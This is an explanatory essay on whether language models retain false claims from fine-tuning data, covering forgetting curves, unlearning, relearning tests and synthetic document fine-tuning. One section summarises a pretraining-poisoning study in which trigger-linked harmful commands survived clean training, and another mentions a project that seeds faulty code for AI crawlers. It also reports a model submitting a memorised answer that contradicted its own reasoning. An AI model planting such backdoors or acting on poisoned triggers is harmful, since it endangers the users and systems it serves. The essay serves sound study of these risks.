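# Whether language models retain false statements in fine-tuning data, and why retention is hard to detect from outside

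## What it means for a model to retain a false statement

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then usually train it further on a smaller, chosen set, which is called fine-tuning. The fine-tuning text may contain false statements, and researchers disagree about what becomes of them in the model. Questioning the finished model settles the matter less often than one might expect.

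Most cake recipes call for an oven at 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text that gives the standard temperature as 450°F. One of their sample training texts is a mock conversation about a curriculum for apprentice chefs, in which the assistant presents 450°F as settled professional practice and cites a textbook, a training manual and a set of curriculum guidelines. The claim that cakes bake at 450°F is a planted claim, meaning a false statement that enters training data through an accident, an attacker or, as here, an experimenter.

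### How fine-tuning works

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose one training sentence reads "Bake the cake at 450°F", and "450" is a single token. After "Bake the cake at", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Before fine-tuning, it might give "350" a probability of 0.70 and "450" a probability of 0.02 (these figures are invented). The training program looks up the probability of the token that follows in the training sentence, 0.02, and takes its logarithm.

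That logarithm is the token's log-probability. It is never above zero, and the further below zero it lies, the less the model expected the token: the natural logarithm of 0.70 is about −0.36, that of 0.02 about −3.9. The log-probability of a whole sentence is the sum over its tokens. Reverse the sign, average over the tokens, and the result is the loss, the number that training tries to lower:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

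where T is the number of tokens and each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. The program then works out, for each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), which small change would lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. It does this for a handful of texts at a time, a batch, and then moves on to the next batch. One full pass through the data is an epoch. Slocum and colleagues typically used batches of eight, so that an epoch over 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each took 5,000 steps. Each occasion on which training updates the model on text containing the claim is an encounter. A claim that stands in one document only gives one encounter per epoch.

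The fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. If anything, a surprising falsehood produces a larger first update than a familiar truth, because its tokens start with a lower probability. The update makes "450" more likely after "Bake the cake at" and makes alternatives such as "350" less likely. The loss doesn't determine how far this change carries over to other wordings, or to a question about bakery ovens that never mentions cake.

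Where a false claim appears in the training text can also affect whether a model retains it. Developers who fine-tune on conversations usually compute the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model isn't directly trained to predict false claims in the user's messages. When Slocum and colleagues did this with mock conversations, their models adopted the false claims less than when the loss covered both sides.

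Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small adapter beside them. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and r is the adapter's rank. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers, while its adapter contains about one million at rank 64 and about 16,000 at rank 1. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. At rank 1, a single epoch implanted false claims much less well, but ten epochs restored strong performance, so using a tiny adapter does not by itself prevent a model from retaining a false claim.

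### Retention as a comparison

If the fine-tuned model answers "450°F" when someone asks about cakes, it may have learned the figure in fine-tuning. It may also have made a mistake it would have made anyway, since many pizza and bread recipes call for 450°F. An answer of "350°F" is also inconclusive, because the model may still differ from what it would have been without the planted claim. Retention is therefore best defined as a lasting difference, caused by the claim, between the model trained with it and the same model trained without it (the reference model).

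Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a formula, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it almost unchanged. The counterfactual memorisation of a text x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x), where S does not contain x]

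Here S is a random subset of the training data, A is the training procedure, A(S) is the resulting model, and M is a score for how well that model predicts x. E is the average over many subsets and many runs, because two runs on the same data never produce exactly the same model. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300, and the same 400 models could be used for every document. The score was per-token accuracy, the share of positions where the model's most probable token is the right one.

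This example uses invented numbers for the cake claim. There are three models of each kind, and each model's score is the probability it assigns to "450" after "The standard temperature for baking a cake is".

| Fine-tuning | Trained with the claim | Trained without it | Difference of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many encounters | 0.50, 0.62, 0.68 (mean 0.60) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 (mean 0.02) | 0.58 |
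| Few encounters | 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 (mean 0.10) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 (mean 0.02) | 0.08 |

Whether retention shows up depends partly on the score. Suppose all six models in the lower row still give "350" the highest probability, even though training on the claim has made "450" five times as likely. Accuracy per token for "450" is then zero in every model, so the measured difference is also zero.

The score also depends on which texts are left out of the reference model's training data. Zhang and colleagues found that a news report about a suspended Texas pupil scored 0.28, while two nearly identical notices about stock options scored about 0.04 each. Models predict such boilerplate well whether or not a particular copy is in the data, because the other copies remain. Likewise, if a thousand documents repeated a planted claim about cake, removing one would change hardly anything, so a fair reference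 model must be trained without any of them. Some texts also scored low because they were so odd that even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

### Verbatim memory, recall and belief

The two models can differ in several ways. Verbatim memory is the ability to reproduce the training text word for word. Recall is stating the claim, in any wording, when asked about it directly. Belief is using the claim as true across varied tasks and when challenged. The word "belief" here describes how the model works and does not assume that it experiences anything.

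A model can retain a false statement as verbatim memory, recall or belief, and one can occur without another. A model with verbatim memory but no recall might, given the first half of a training sentence about professional bakers, complete it exactly, including the 450°F figure, yet answer "350°F" to a plain question about cakes. A model with recall but no belief might answer "450°F" to the question but write a recipe at 350°F, or drop the higher figure at the first objection. Belief can also occur without verbatim memory. A model trained once on thousands of differently worded documents might set every oven to 450°F and defend the choice, but be unable to reproduce any sentence it was trained on.

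To test for belief, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, all of which depend on the temperature only indirectly. They also put the model under pressure to abandon the claim. In one test, they told it in the prompt that its fine-tuning had contained something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Their framework also includes whether the claim looks like a true statement in the model's internal activity, which is a different kind of evidence because it does not depend on the model's answers.

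Belief in this sense comes in degrees and can vary with the task. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on an inverse-cube law of gravity. The model applied the law when solving physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, describes a case of recall without belief. The correct answer to a geometry problem was 24, but training had rewarded 48 because the problem was mislabelled. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly worked out 24 but kept writing 48, which it finally submitted. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation behind that answer and found an internal feature promoting "48" that was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. The case shows that a memorised answer can disagree with the model's own working. It provides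 little evidence about how often fine-tuning on false text causes the same disagreement, because this training rewarded answers rather than teaching the model to predict text.

### How false statements get into the data

Some falsehoods begin as plain errors, like that wrong label, and spread through pages that developers scrape from the web. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, where digitisation had joined words from neighbouring columns. Decades later, a mistranslation from Farsi probably helped the term spread, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. The researchers gave models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase and the older GPT-2 did not, which pointed to the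 web archive CommonCrawl as the likeliest source. This is a rough with-and-without comparison, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ in many ways besides whether their training data contained the phrase.

Machine-written text is another way for false statements to enter fine-tuning data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The habit spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI reuses model outputs as fine-tuning text, and when its staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". These metaphors were a habit of style, but a false statement in a model's outputs could enter fine-tuning data the same way.

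Fiction can also appear in training data without the text that marks it as fiction. Anthropic reported in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that about 150,000 transcripts from one of its own published experiments had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that set up the fictional scenario. An early version of the model sometimes referred to the scenario's invented poultry company, Jones Foods, as if it had really been involved in the model's training. Further training on corrective examples removed most, but not all, of this behaviour.

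Some false material is planted deliberately for models to learn from. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners links to faulty computer code to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. It is unknown whether any of this code has affected a finished model. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* recounts how a Swedish team invented a disease, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. Chatbots later presented the disease as real, but it can be hard to tell whether a model retained such a claim, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page it has just fetched.

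### What a tester can see

An outside tester can normally only send a model prompts and read its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access and point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the range of possible prompts. For the cake claim, the tester can run behavioural tests, which use only the text a model produces, and hope that one of the prompts brings out "450".

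Some services also return token probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns the log-probability of each token in the answer and up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. If "450" ranks sixth, the tester does not see its probability. Even this limited access is not always available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users on OpenAI's forum reported that the probabilities were missing for GPT-5.2 and that the list of alternatives was empty for GPT-5.4.

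Someone with white-box access has the model's weights, and can compute the probability of any sentence and read the model's internal activity while it processes the cake claim. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also counts the training data, the training settings and the saved intermediate versions of the model as part of white-box access. For retention, these matter as much as the weights, because without them nobody can train the proper reference model, which would differ from the fine-tuned model only by the cake claim. Someone who downloads a published model often has the weights but not the data. The best available substitute is then the model as it was before fine-tuning, which differs from the fine-tuned one by everything in the fine-tuning set.

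There are three views on what such a comparison would find. The first is that a few false statements have little effect among the many other texts in training, so the model handles cake baking much as it did before. The second is that the model adopts the claim and uses 450°F wherever oven temperature matters. The third is that the model keeps the wording and can reproduce it given the right cue, but never relies on the claim being true.

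## The case that a few false statements are diluted and forgotten

A fine-tuning set may contain tens of thousands of texts, with a false statement in only a few of them. On the first of the three views, the model forgets a statement this rare, and would forget an equally rare true statement in the same way. Training on a sentence about baking cakes at 450°F makes the model slightly more likely to answer "450°F". Later training on other subjects changes the same weights and gradually undoes that increase. If the claim appears again before the increase is gone, the increases add up. If it appears rarely or never again, "450°F" stays so improbable that the model keeps answering "350°F".

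### Measuring the rise and the decline

The main evidence for this mechanism comes from pretraining. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked invented facts step by step. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon, so that no model could have seen the facts before. They then resumed pretraining from checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OLMo, a language model with published training data, and inserted the passages into the ordinary batches. Forty passages appeared ten times each in identical wording, once every 100 steps. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but in a new paraphrase each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. After these 1,000 steps, pretraining continued without the passages for another 1,500.

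Each passage had 15 test sentences with the ending left off. Five came word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases of those, and five required the model to combine several facts. At every step the researchers recorded the log-probability of the correct ending.

They defined two measures. Write ℓ(q, s) for the log-probability of the correct ending of test sentence q at training step s. Let t_i be the step of the i-th encounter, and p_i the step within the next 50 at which ℓ is highest. (The peak comes slightly late because the training program carries part of each update over into the following steps.) Effectivity is the immediate gain from one encounter:

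effectivity(q, i) = ℓ(q, p_i) − ℓ(q, t_i)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak. With N encounters in all, it is

retainability(q, t) = [ℓ(q, p_N + t) − ℓ(q, t_1)] / [ℓ(q, p_N) − ℓ(q, t_1)]

Retainability equals 1 at the last peak, and 0 once the log-probability has fallen back to where it stood before the first encounter.

The log-probability jumped after every encounter, then fell until the next one. The jump was largest for exact wording and smallest for combined facts. A model with 7 billion parameters (weights) gained more per encounter than one with 1 billion, but checkpoints from late in pretraining gained no more than early ones. Duplicates produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, so the two groups were at a similar level by step 2,000.

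When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, it fell along a nearly straight line. The steepness of that line is the decay constant, a:

loss of retainability between step t and step u = a × log(u / t)

A larger constant means faster forgetting. The table gives the constants for the 7-billion-parameter model at checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

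| Test sentences | Duplicates (early, middle, late) | Paraphrases (early, middle, late) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.26, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.21, 0.18 |
| Reworded | 0.24, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.21 |
| Combined facts | 0.18, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.14, 0.15, 0.19 |

Paraphrased passages faded more slowly than duplicates in seven of the nine comparisons, which Chang and colleagues give as one reason deduplication helps models. But the advantage is small and inconsistent. In the 1-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, paraphrases faded slightly faster than duplicates on exact wording (0.26 against 0.24). Duplicates faded more slowly at the late checkpoint than at the earlier ones because the learning rate, which scales the size of every update, was lower. When the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same rate, forgetting was no longer slower at the late one.

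### A worked example

Chang and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm, but their numbers fit only base 10. Their lines reach zero at around 11 on a scale of log tokens, which in base 10 is about 100 billion tokens. With natural logarithms it would be about 60,000 tokens, fewer than the 4 million used in a single step of their training. The decay constant is therefore the share of the original gain that disappears each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

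For duplicates at the middle checkpoint, tested on exact wording, the constant is 0.25 and the line reaches zero at about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The share left after t steps is 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 / t). Suppose ten encounters with the cake claim raise the natural log-probability of "450" by 2 (an invented figure), from −3.9 to −1.9. Its probability then rises from 0.02 to about 0.15.

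| Steps since the last peak | Share of the gain left | Log-probability of "450" | Probability of "450" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | −2.2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 60% | −2.7 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 35% | −3.2 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 10% | −3.7 | 0.024 |
| 25,000 | 0% | −3.9 | 0.02 |

Forgetting is quick at first and then very slow. The first 100 steps remove 40% of the gain, and the next 900 remove only another 25%. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the experiment ended about 1,500 steps after the last insertion.

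### The learnability threshold

If a claim appears every 5,000 steps, some of the gain from each encounter remains at the next, so the claim's log-probability rises over time. If it appears only every 50,000 steps, the gain is lost before the next encounter, and the model never comes to state the claim, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which gains still accumulate the learnability threshold. They propose that it explains why language models know popular facts and miss obscure ones.

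The threshold is a hypothesis based on extending a line well past the data. Chang and colleagues describe the decay as a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is logarithmic decay, which reaches zero. A true power law would only approach zero, so some trace of the claim would survive any interval. Measurements over 1,500 steps are weak evidence about which curve holds at 25,000. The researchers note that the real threshold may differ from the point where their lines cross zero, and they did not test whether the models would state the facts in their answers.

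Their figures also need some conversion before they can be applied to fine-tuning, which uses much smaller batches. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the line for the same duplicates became steeper (0.31) and reached zero after about 11,000 steps. If the same held for a fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps, the typical length in Slocum and colleagues' work, a claim encountered only at the very start would keep about a tenth of its gain. A claim last encountered 100 steps before the end would keep more than 60%. The calculation is rough, since learning rates and training methods also differ, but it suggests a weakness in the dilution view. Dilution requires a good deal of later training, and a claim near the end of the last training stage gets almost none.

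### Later studies of how models learn and lose facts

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments within a single training run, training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 210 billion tokens. One experiment used invented facts of the kind Chang and colleagues had introduced. Every 1,000 steps, a control program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they appeared, to keep that probability on a set course. Even with this deliberate, continually adjusted exposure, the model answered only 25% of the questions about the facts correctly at the end of training.

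In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk added benchmark questions and their correct answers to the training data. Four repetitions raised the final score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. They also added faint numerical noise to some texts as a watermark, and found it easier to detect in texts from late in training. Both results are consistent with the idea that the effects of seeing a text accumulate with repetition and fade as training continues.

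Frequency and timing do not fully account for retention. *LMEnt* (2025) traced facts in models back to their pretraining text and found that models gained and lost facts throughout training. The number of times a fact appeared did not by itself explain which ones they kept. More passes over the same text may not make a model retain a fact either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of two Llama models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia documents. Factual recall in the 8-billion-parameter model fluctuated around its starting level. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it rose and then fell in the last epochs. The model was still training on the documents at that point, so a long absence of the facts from training can't explain the decline.

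Fine-tuning adds another obstacle, because a model that has already learned many facts may be slow to learn new ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested each person's facts in wordings not used for that person in training, so a model could not succeed by memorising sentences.

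Learning went through three phases. First the model learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that has no information about any individual. During this plateau it formed the attention pathways that connect a name with its attributes. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by copying the attention patterns of a more fully trained model into a new one, which then learned without a plateau. The model learned facts about individuals only in the last phase. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which fits the idea that a model needs several biographies of a person before it can associate the attributes with that person.

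Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the old ones collapsed, while it had learned hardly anything about the new ones. The model had begun making confident wrong guesses about unfamiliar people as soon as it learned about the people in its original training data, and fine-tuning had to undo those guesses before it could add new facts. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the old facts recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

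This gives two reasons to expect planted claims to disappear. The model may see a claim too few times for the slow learning to begin, and the next round of fine-tuning could damage whatever it does learn. The comparison is limited because these models were tiny and the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of new facts. The results might differ for a few falsehoods in a set of otherwise ordinary conversations.

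### Gone, or harder to reach

Falling probabilities and wrong answers show that a model has become less likely to produce a claim, but not whether later training has removed the claim from the weights or only made it harder to retrieve.

Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that models may retain facts they seem to have forgotten. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, they trained the older models BERT and GPT-2 on 23 kinds of fact, one kind at a time, in repeated cycles. Models without pretraining lost each kind as soon as training moved to the next, no matter how many times the cycle repeated. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but kept more with each cycle. In the early cycles, they also saw what they call memory collapse, in which a kind of fact seemed to vanish, then quickly came back after the model had trained on an unrelated kind.

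Palit, Draye and colleagues, including Zucchet, reproduced such a return under controlled conditions and worked out a cause in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They pretrained a model on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people whose answers overlapped only with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As the model learned them, recall of group A partly returned, although no biography from that group had reappeared in training. Recall of group A then went into a slow, lasting decline.

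Their explanation treats each fact as a link from a key, the subject, to an answer. The keys have something in common as well as something of their own:

key of fact i = √α × (shared part) + √(1 − α) × (part specific to fact i)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much they share. An update on a new fact acts on the shared part too, so it pushes the internal states of all the old facts in one common direction, at a speed proportional to α. If the new answers come from a narrow range, the push favors that range, and the old answers lose out even though the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common push starts to get in their way, and because the network rescales its internal states to a fixed size, further training takes the push back. Changes specific to each old fact keep building up meanwhile, and these cause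 the lasting loss.

Palit and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the models. In the model trained on biographies, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. But when the new answers overlapped with both groups, there was no collapse or return, and both groups eroded steadily, as the dilution view predicts. Where the collapse does occur, a tester who asks about cakes just after fine-tuning on a narrow subject might get "350°F" from a model that would say "450°F" again a few thousand steps later.

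O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from an ordinary language model. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10°C. When training only repeated each statement in two fixed formats, the final model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. When training used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly.

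To separate the effect of the first training from that of later training, the researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, varying the style of each stage independently. Accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9% after repetitive later training and 44% to 48% after varied later training, regardless of the style in which the model had learned that fact. This agrees with one part of the dilution view, that whether a model retains a claim depends heavily on the text it is trained on afterward.

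O'Neill and colleagues then examined the 54 cases, counting repeated runs, in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. The log-probability of the original statement had kept a median of 69% of its gain from training. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact that came later in the sequence, so the newer facts seem to have displaced the old one in the answers. The researchers note that they measured one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers. They also measured the gain relative to the original model. A stricter comparison would use a reference model trained on the other nineteen facts, since training on odd statements of this kind might make all of them more likely.

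A similar time lag appears in a much simpler setting. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and the matching internal representations stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps. The time until the behaviour stopped grew in inverse proportion to the learning rate, while the time until the representations decayed grew with the inverse square. Halving the learning rate would double the first and quadruple the second, lengthening the period in which a model retains something it no longer produces. Luo and colleagues found a similar lag in a bilingual model fine-tuned on only one language.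 However, grammar rules and languages appear throughout much of the training text, and a claim from three documents may be learned much less firmly to begin with.

### Relearning tests

Teaching a model a claim it seems to have forgotten can show whether the claim left a trace. If the model relearns it in fewer steps than a reference model needs to learn it for the first time, some effect of the first training has survived. Psychologists call this faster relearning "savings".

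*Lost but not erased* (2026) applied the test to speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another, like children adopted abroad. When retrained on their first language, the models reached a fixed level of accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models never exposed to it, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from a different first language. The second comparison rules out the explanation that any earlier language would have helped. The saving is modest, and it concerns the sounds of a whole language rather than a few statements.

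For a single fact the method has an awkward flaw: the test teaches the model the very thing that the tester hopes to find. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, got round this by retraining on different facts. They worked on unlearning, meaning extra training designed to remove chosen knowledge from a model. After unlearning a set of mutually independent facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since none of the retrained facts helps anyone guess the others, correct answers on the last fifth must come from information that was still in the weights. Their score was

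recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out fifth. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods in the study. One of those methods trained the model on wrong answers, much as the cake documents do. The correct answers were still there underneath. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, went further and found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore a model's performance on supposedly unlearned material.

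The exception in Deeb and Roger's results matters more for planted claims than their general finding does. They fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then used unlearning methods to remove them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate after retraining was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so low scores here are close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, a falsehood learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one learned in pretraining, and the dilution view would be strongest for false statements in fine-tuning data.

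That conclusion is tentative because it rests on a single set of fine-tuned facts, and the third method left the birthdays largely recoverable. Unlearning also targets the chosen facts directly, whereas ordinary later training affects them only incidentally. In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays using the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. Fine-tuned facts can therefore remain in a model that has stopped giving them. Deeb and Roger also point out that failure to recover a fact doesn't prove it is gone, because different facts might be hidden in different parts of the model.

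### Planted content that survives clean training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent challenge to the idea that later training removes the effects of planted text. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which was planted. The planted text linked a trigger, a certain kind of string in the input, with a harmful computer command. The researchers then trained each model as an agent to operate a computer through typed commands, using only clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning.

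The planted behaviour persisted through all three stages. When the trigger could occur in ordinary requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts contained the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was a rare string, the final figure was 10.5%. Models without planted text never produced the command, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones in tests of ability on ordinary requests. The rate was low straight after pretraining and rose only after clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format an agent uses, so a tester who found little in the pretrained model would have been wrong to conclude the same about the finished one.

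The effect depended on both model size and the number of planted documents. Under the ordinary trigger, the final rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. The planted share of 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents, far more than a few false statements. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents in a single training run, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts. Because the effect was so weak, this is better evidence against its complete disappearance than against dilution.

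A planted behaviour also differs from a planted factual claim in ways that probably help the behaviour survive. It depends on a trigger that clean data hardly ever contains, so later training seldom teaches the model to respond differently to that trigger. By contrast, any later recipe that gives 350°F raises the probability of the competing answer in the context where the cake claim would appear. The tests for retention also differ, because the agent only has to emit one fixed command, while a claim that the model treats as true has to affect recipes, oven settings and arguments.

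Later training data may not mention some false claims, such as those about an invented disease, so no text corrects them. Claims can still fade without being contradicted. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, training on unrelated text was enough to wear down the model's gain on claims about a Martian government. A claim should fade more slowly when nothing contradicts it, but nobody has yet measured how much more slowly in a fine-tuned model.

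## The case that false statements become part of what the model treats as true

The weights that make a model more likely to write "450" after "Bake the cake at" also help produce its recipes, its kitchen safety advice and its estimates of what an oven costs to run. On the second view, training on enough text written as if 450°F were correct changes all of these together, and the model keeps giving that figure when someone objects.

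Most of the evidence comes from researchers who plant false claims that they want the model to retain. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for this technique. A developer could overwrite a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with plausible errors, or convince a misaligned model that a nonexistent opportunity for misconduct is real and see whether it tries to exploit it. Neither use works if the model merely repeats the claim on request, so these researchers had good reason to test how much a planted claim affects the model's other answers and behavior.

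### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on many machine-generated documents, all written as if a chosen claim were true. It starts from a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. In one that Slocum and colleagues used, financial traders unknowingly place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The description includes a discoverer (a Dr. Elena Marconi, in 2018), an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-scanning study and a hedge fund that profits from the effect. Such detail makes the claim easier to accept. It also settles questions that a bare statement leaves open. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, one such question is whether a year would still last as long.

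A language model writes the rest. It reduces the universe context to a list of key facts and proposes kinds of document that might mention each one, such as news articles or textbook chapters. It turns each kind into specific ideas, writes several documents for every idea, and then criticises and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and consistent. Wang and colleagues at first reported that the rewriting greatly strengthened belief. They corrected this in June 2025, after finding that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly.

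The developer then trains the model on the documents as if they were extra pretraining text. Wang and colleagues mostly used 40,000 documents and the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and began every synthetic document with a short marker, which they left out of the loss calculation. Without these two measures, the models kept bringing up the planted subject. One planted claim was a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. When asked how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases in general, a model trained on that account gave Relyvrio as an example. The marker ties this habit to a cue that users' questions never contain. The models still answered in line with the claim when the cue was absent, so the marker reduced how often they raised the subject but had little effect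 on the belief.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues wrote a second universe context for the true version of each claim and used the two contexts to build four tests. Two were multiple-choice tests, one of which offered only the true and false versions as answers. The third used open questions, and another model graded the answers. In the fourth and hardest, the model saw both contexts in full and had to reason about which was more likely to be true. Scores on this last test were highest for false events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its pretraining data ends), lower for false events before the cutoff, and lowest for claims that contradict basic knowledge.

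### The main experiment

Slocum and colleagues extended this work with 24 false claims, grouped into four classes by plausibility. They usually planted one claim at a time in the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

| Class | Example of a planted claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
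| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared this training with two methods that take less compute, prompting and direct editing of the weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. To edit the weights, they used AlphaEdit, which calculates a change that replaces one association with another, such as changing the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F. Each edit needs a compact subject and a compact object, so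 the researchers had to break each universe context into single-sentence claims and edit them in separately. This approach suits a claim like "the capital of France is Rome" much better than a story about a close referendum.

The researchers wanted to measure belief depth, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It has three parts: generality (the model uses the fact in related tasks), robustness (the fact survives scrutiny and challenge) and internal representation (the model's activity on the fact resembles its activity on true statements). For the behavioural tests, Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false or the true version, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Each score is a share of the clear answers only, so a model that often hedged could still score highly.

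### Using the claim in other tasks

Models generalized well from false claims after fine-tuning or prompting, but badly after direct editing. On practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, fine-tuned and prompted models acted on the false claim at high rates for every class of claim except the egregious one. They also applied the claim when answering questions about its consequences and when making Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of a quantity several steps removed from the claim. The effect sometimes extended to distant topics, as when a planted law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

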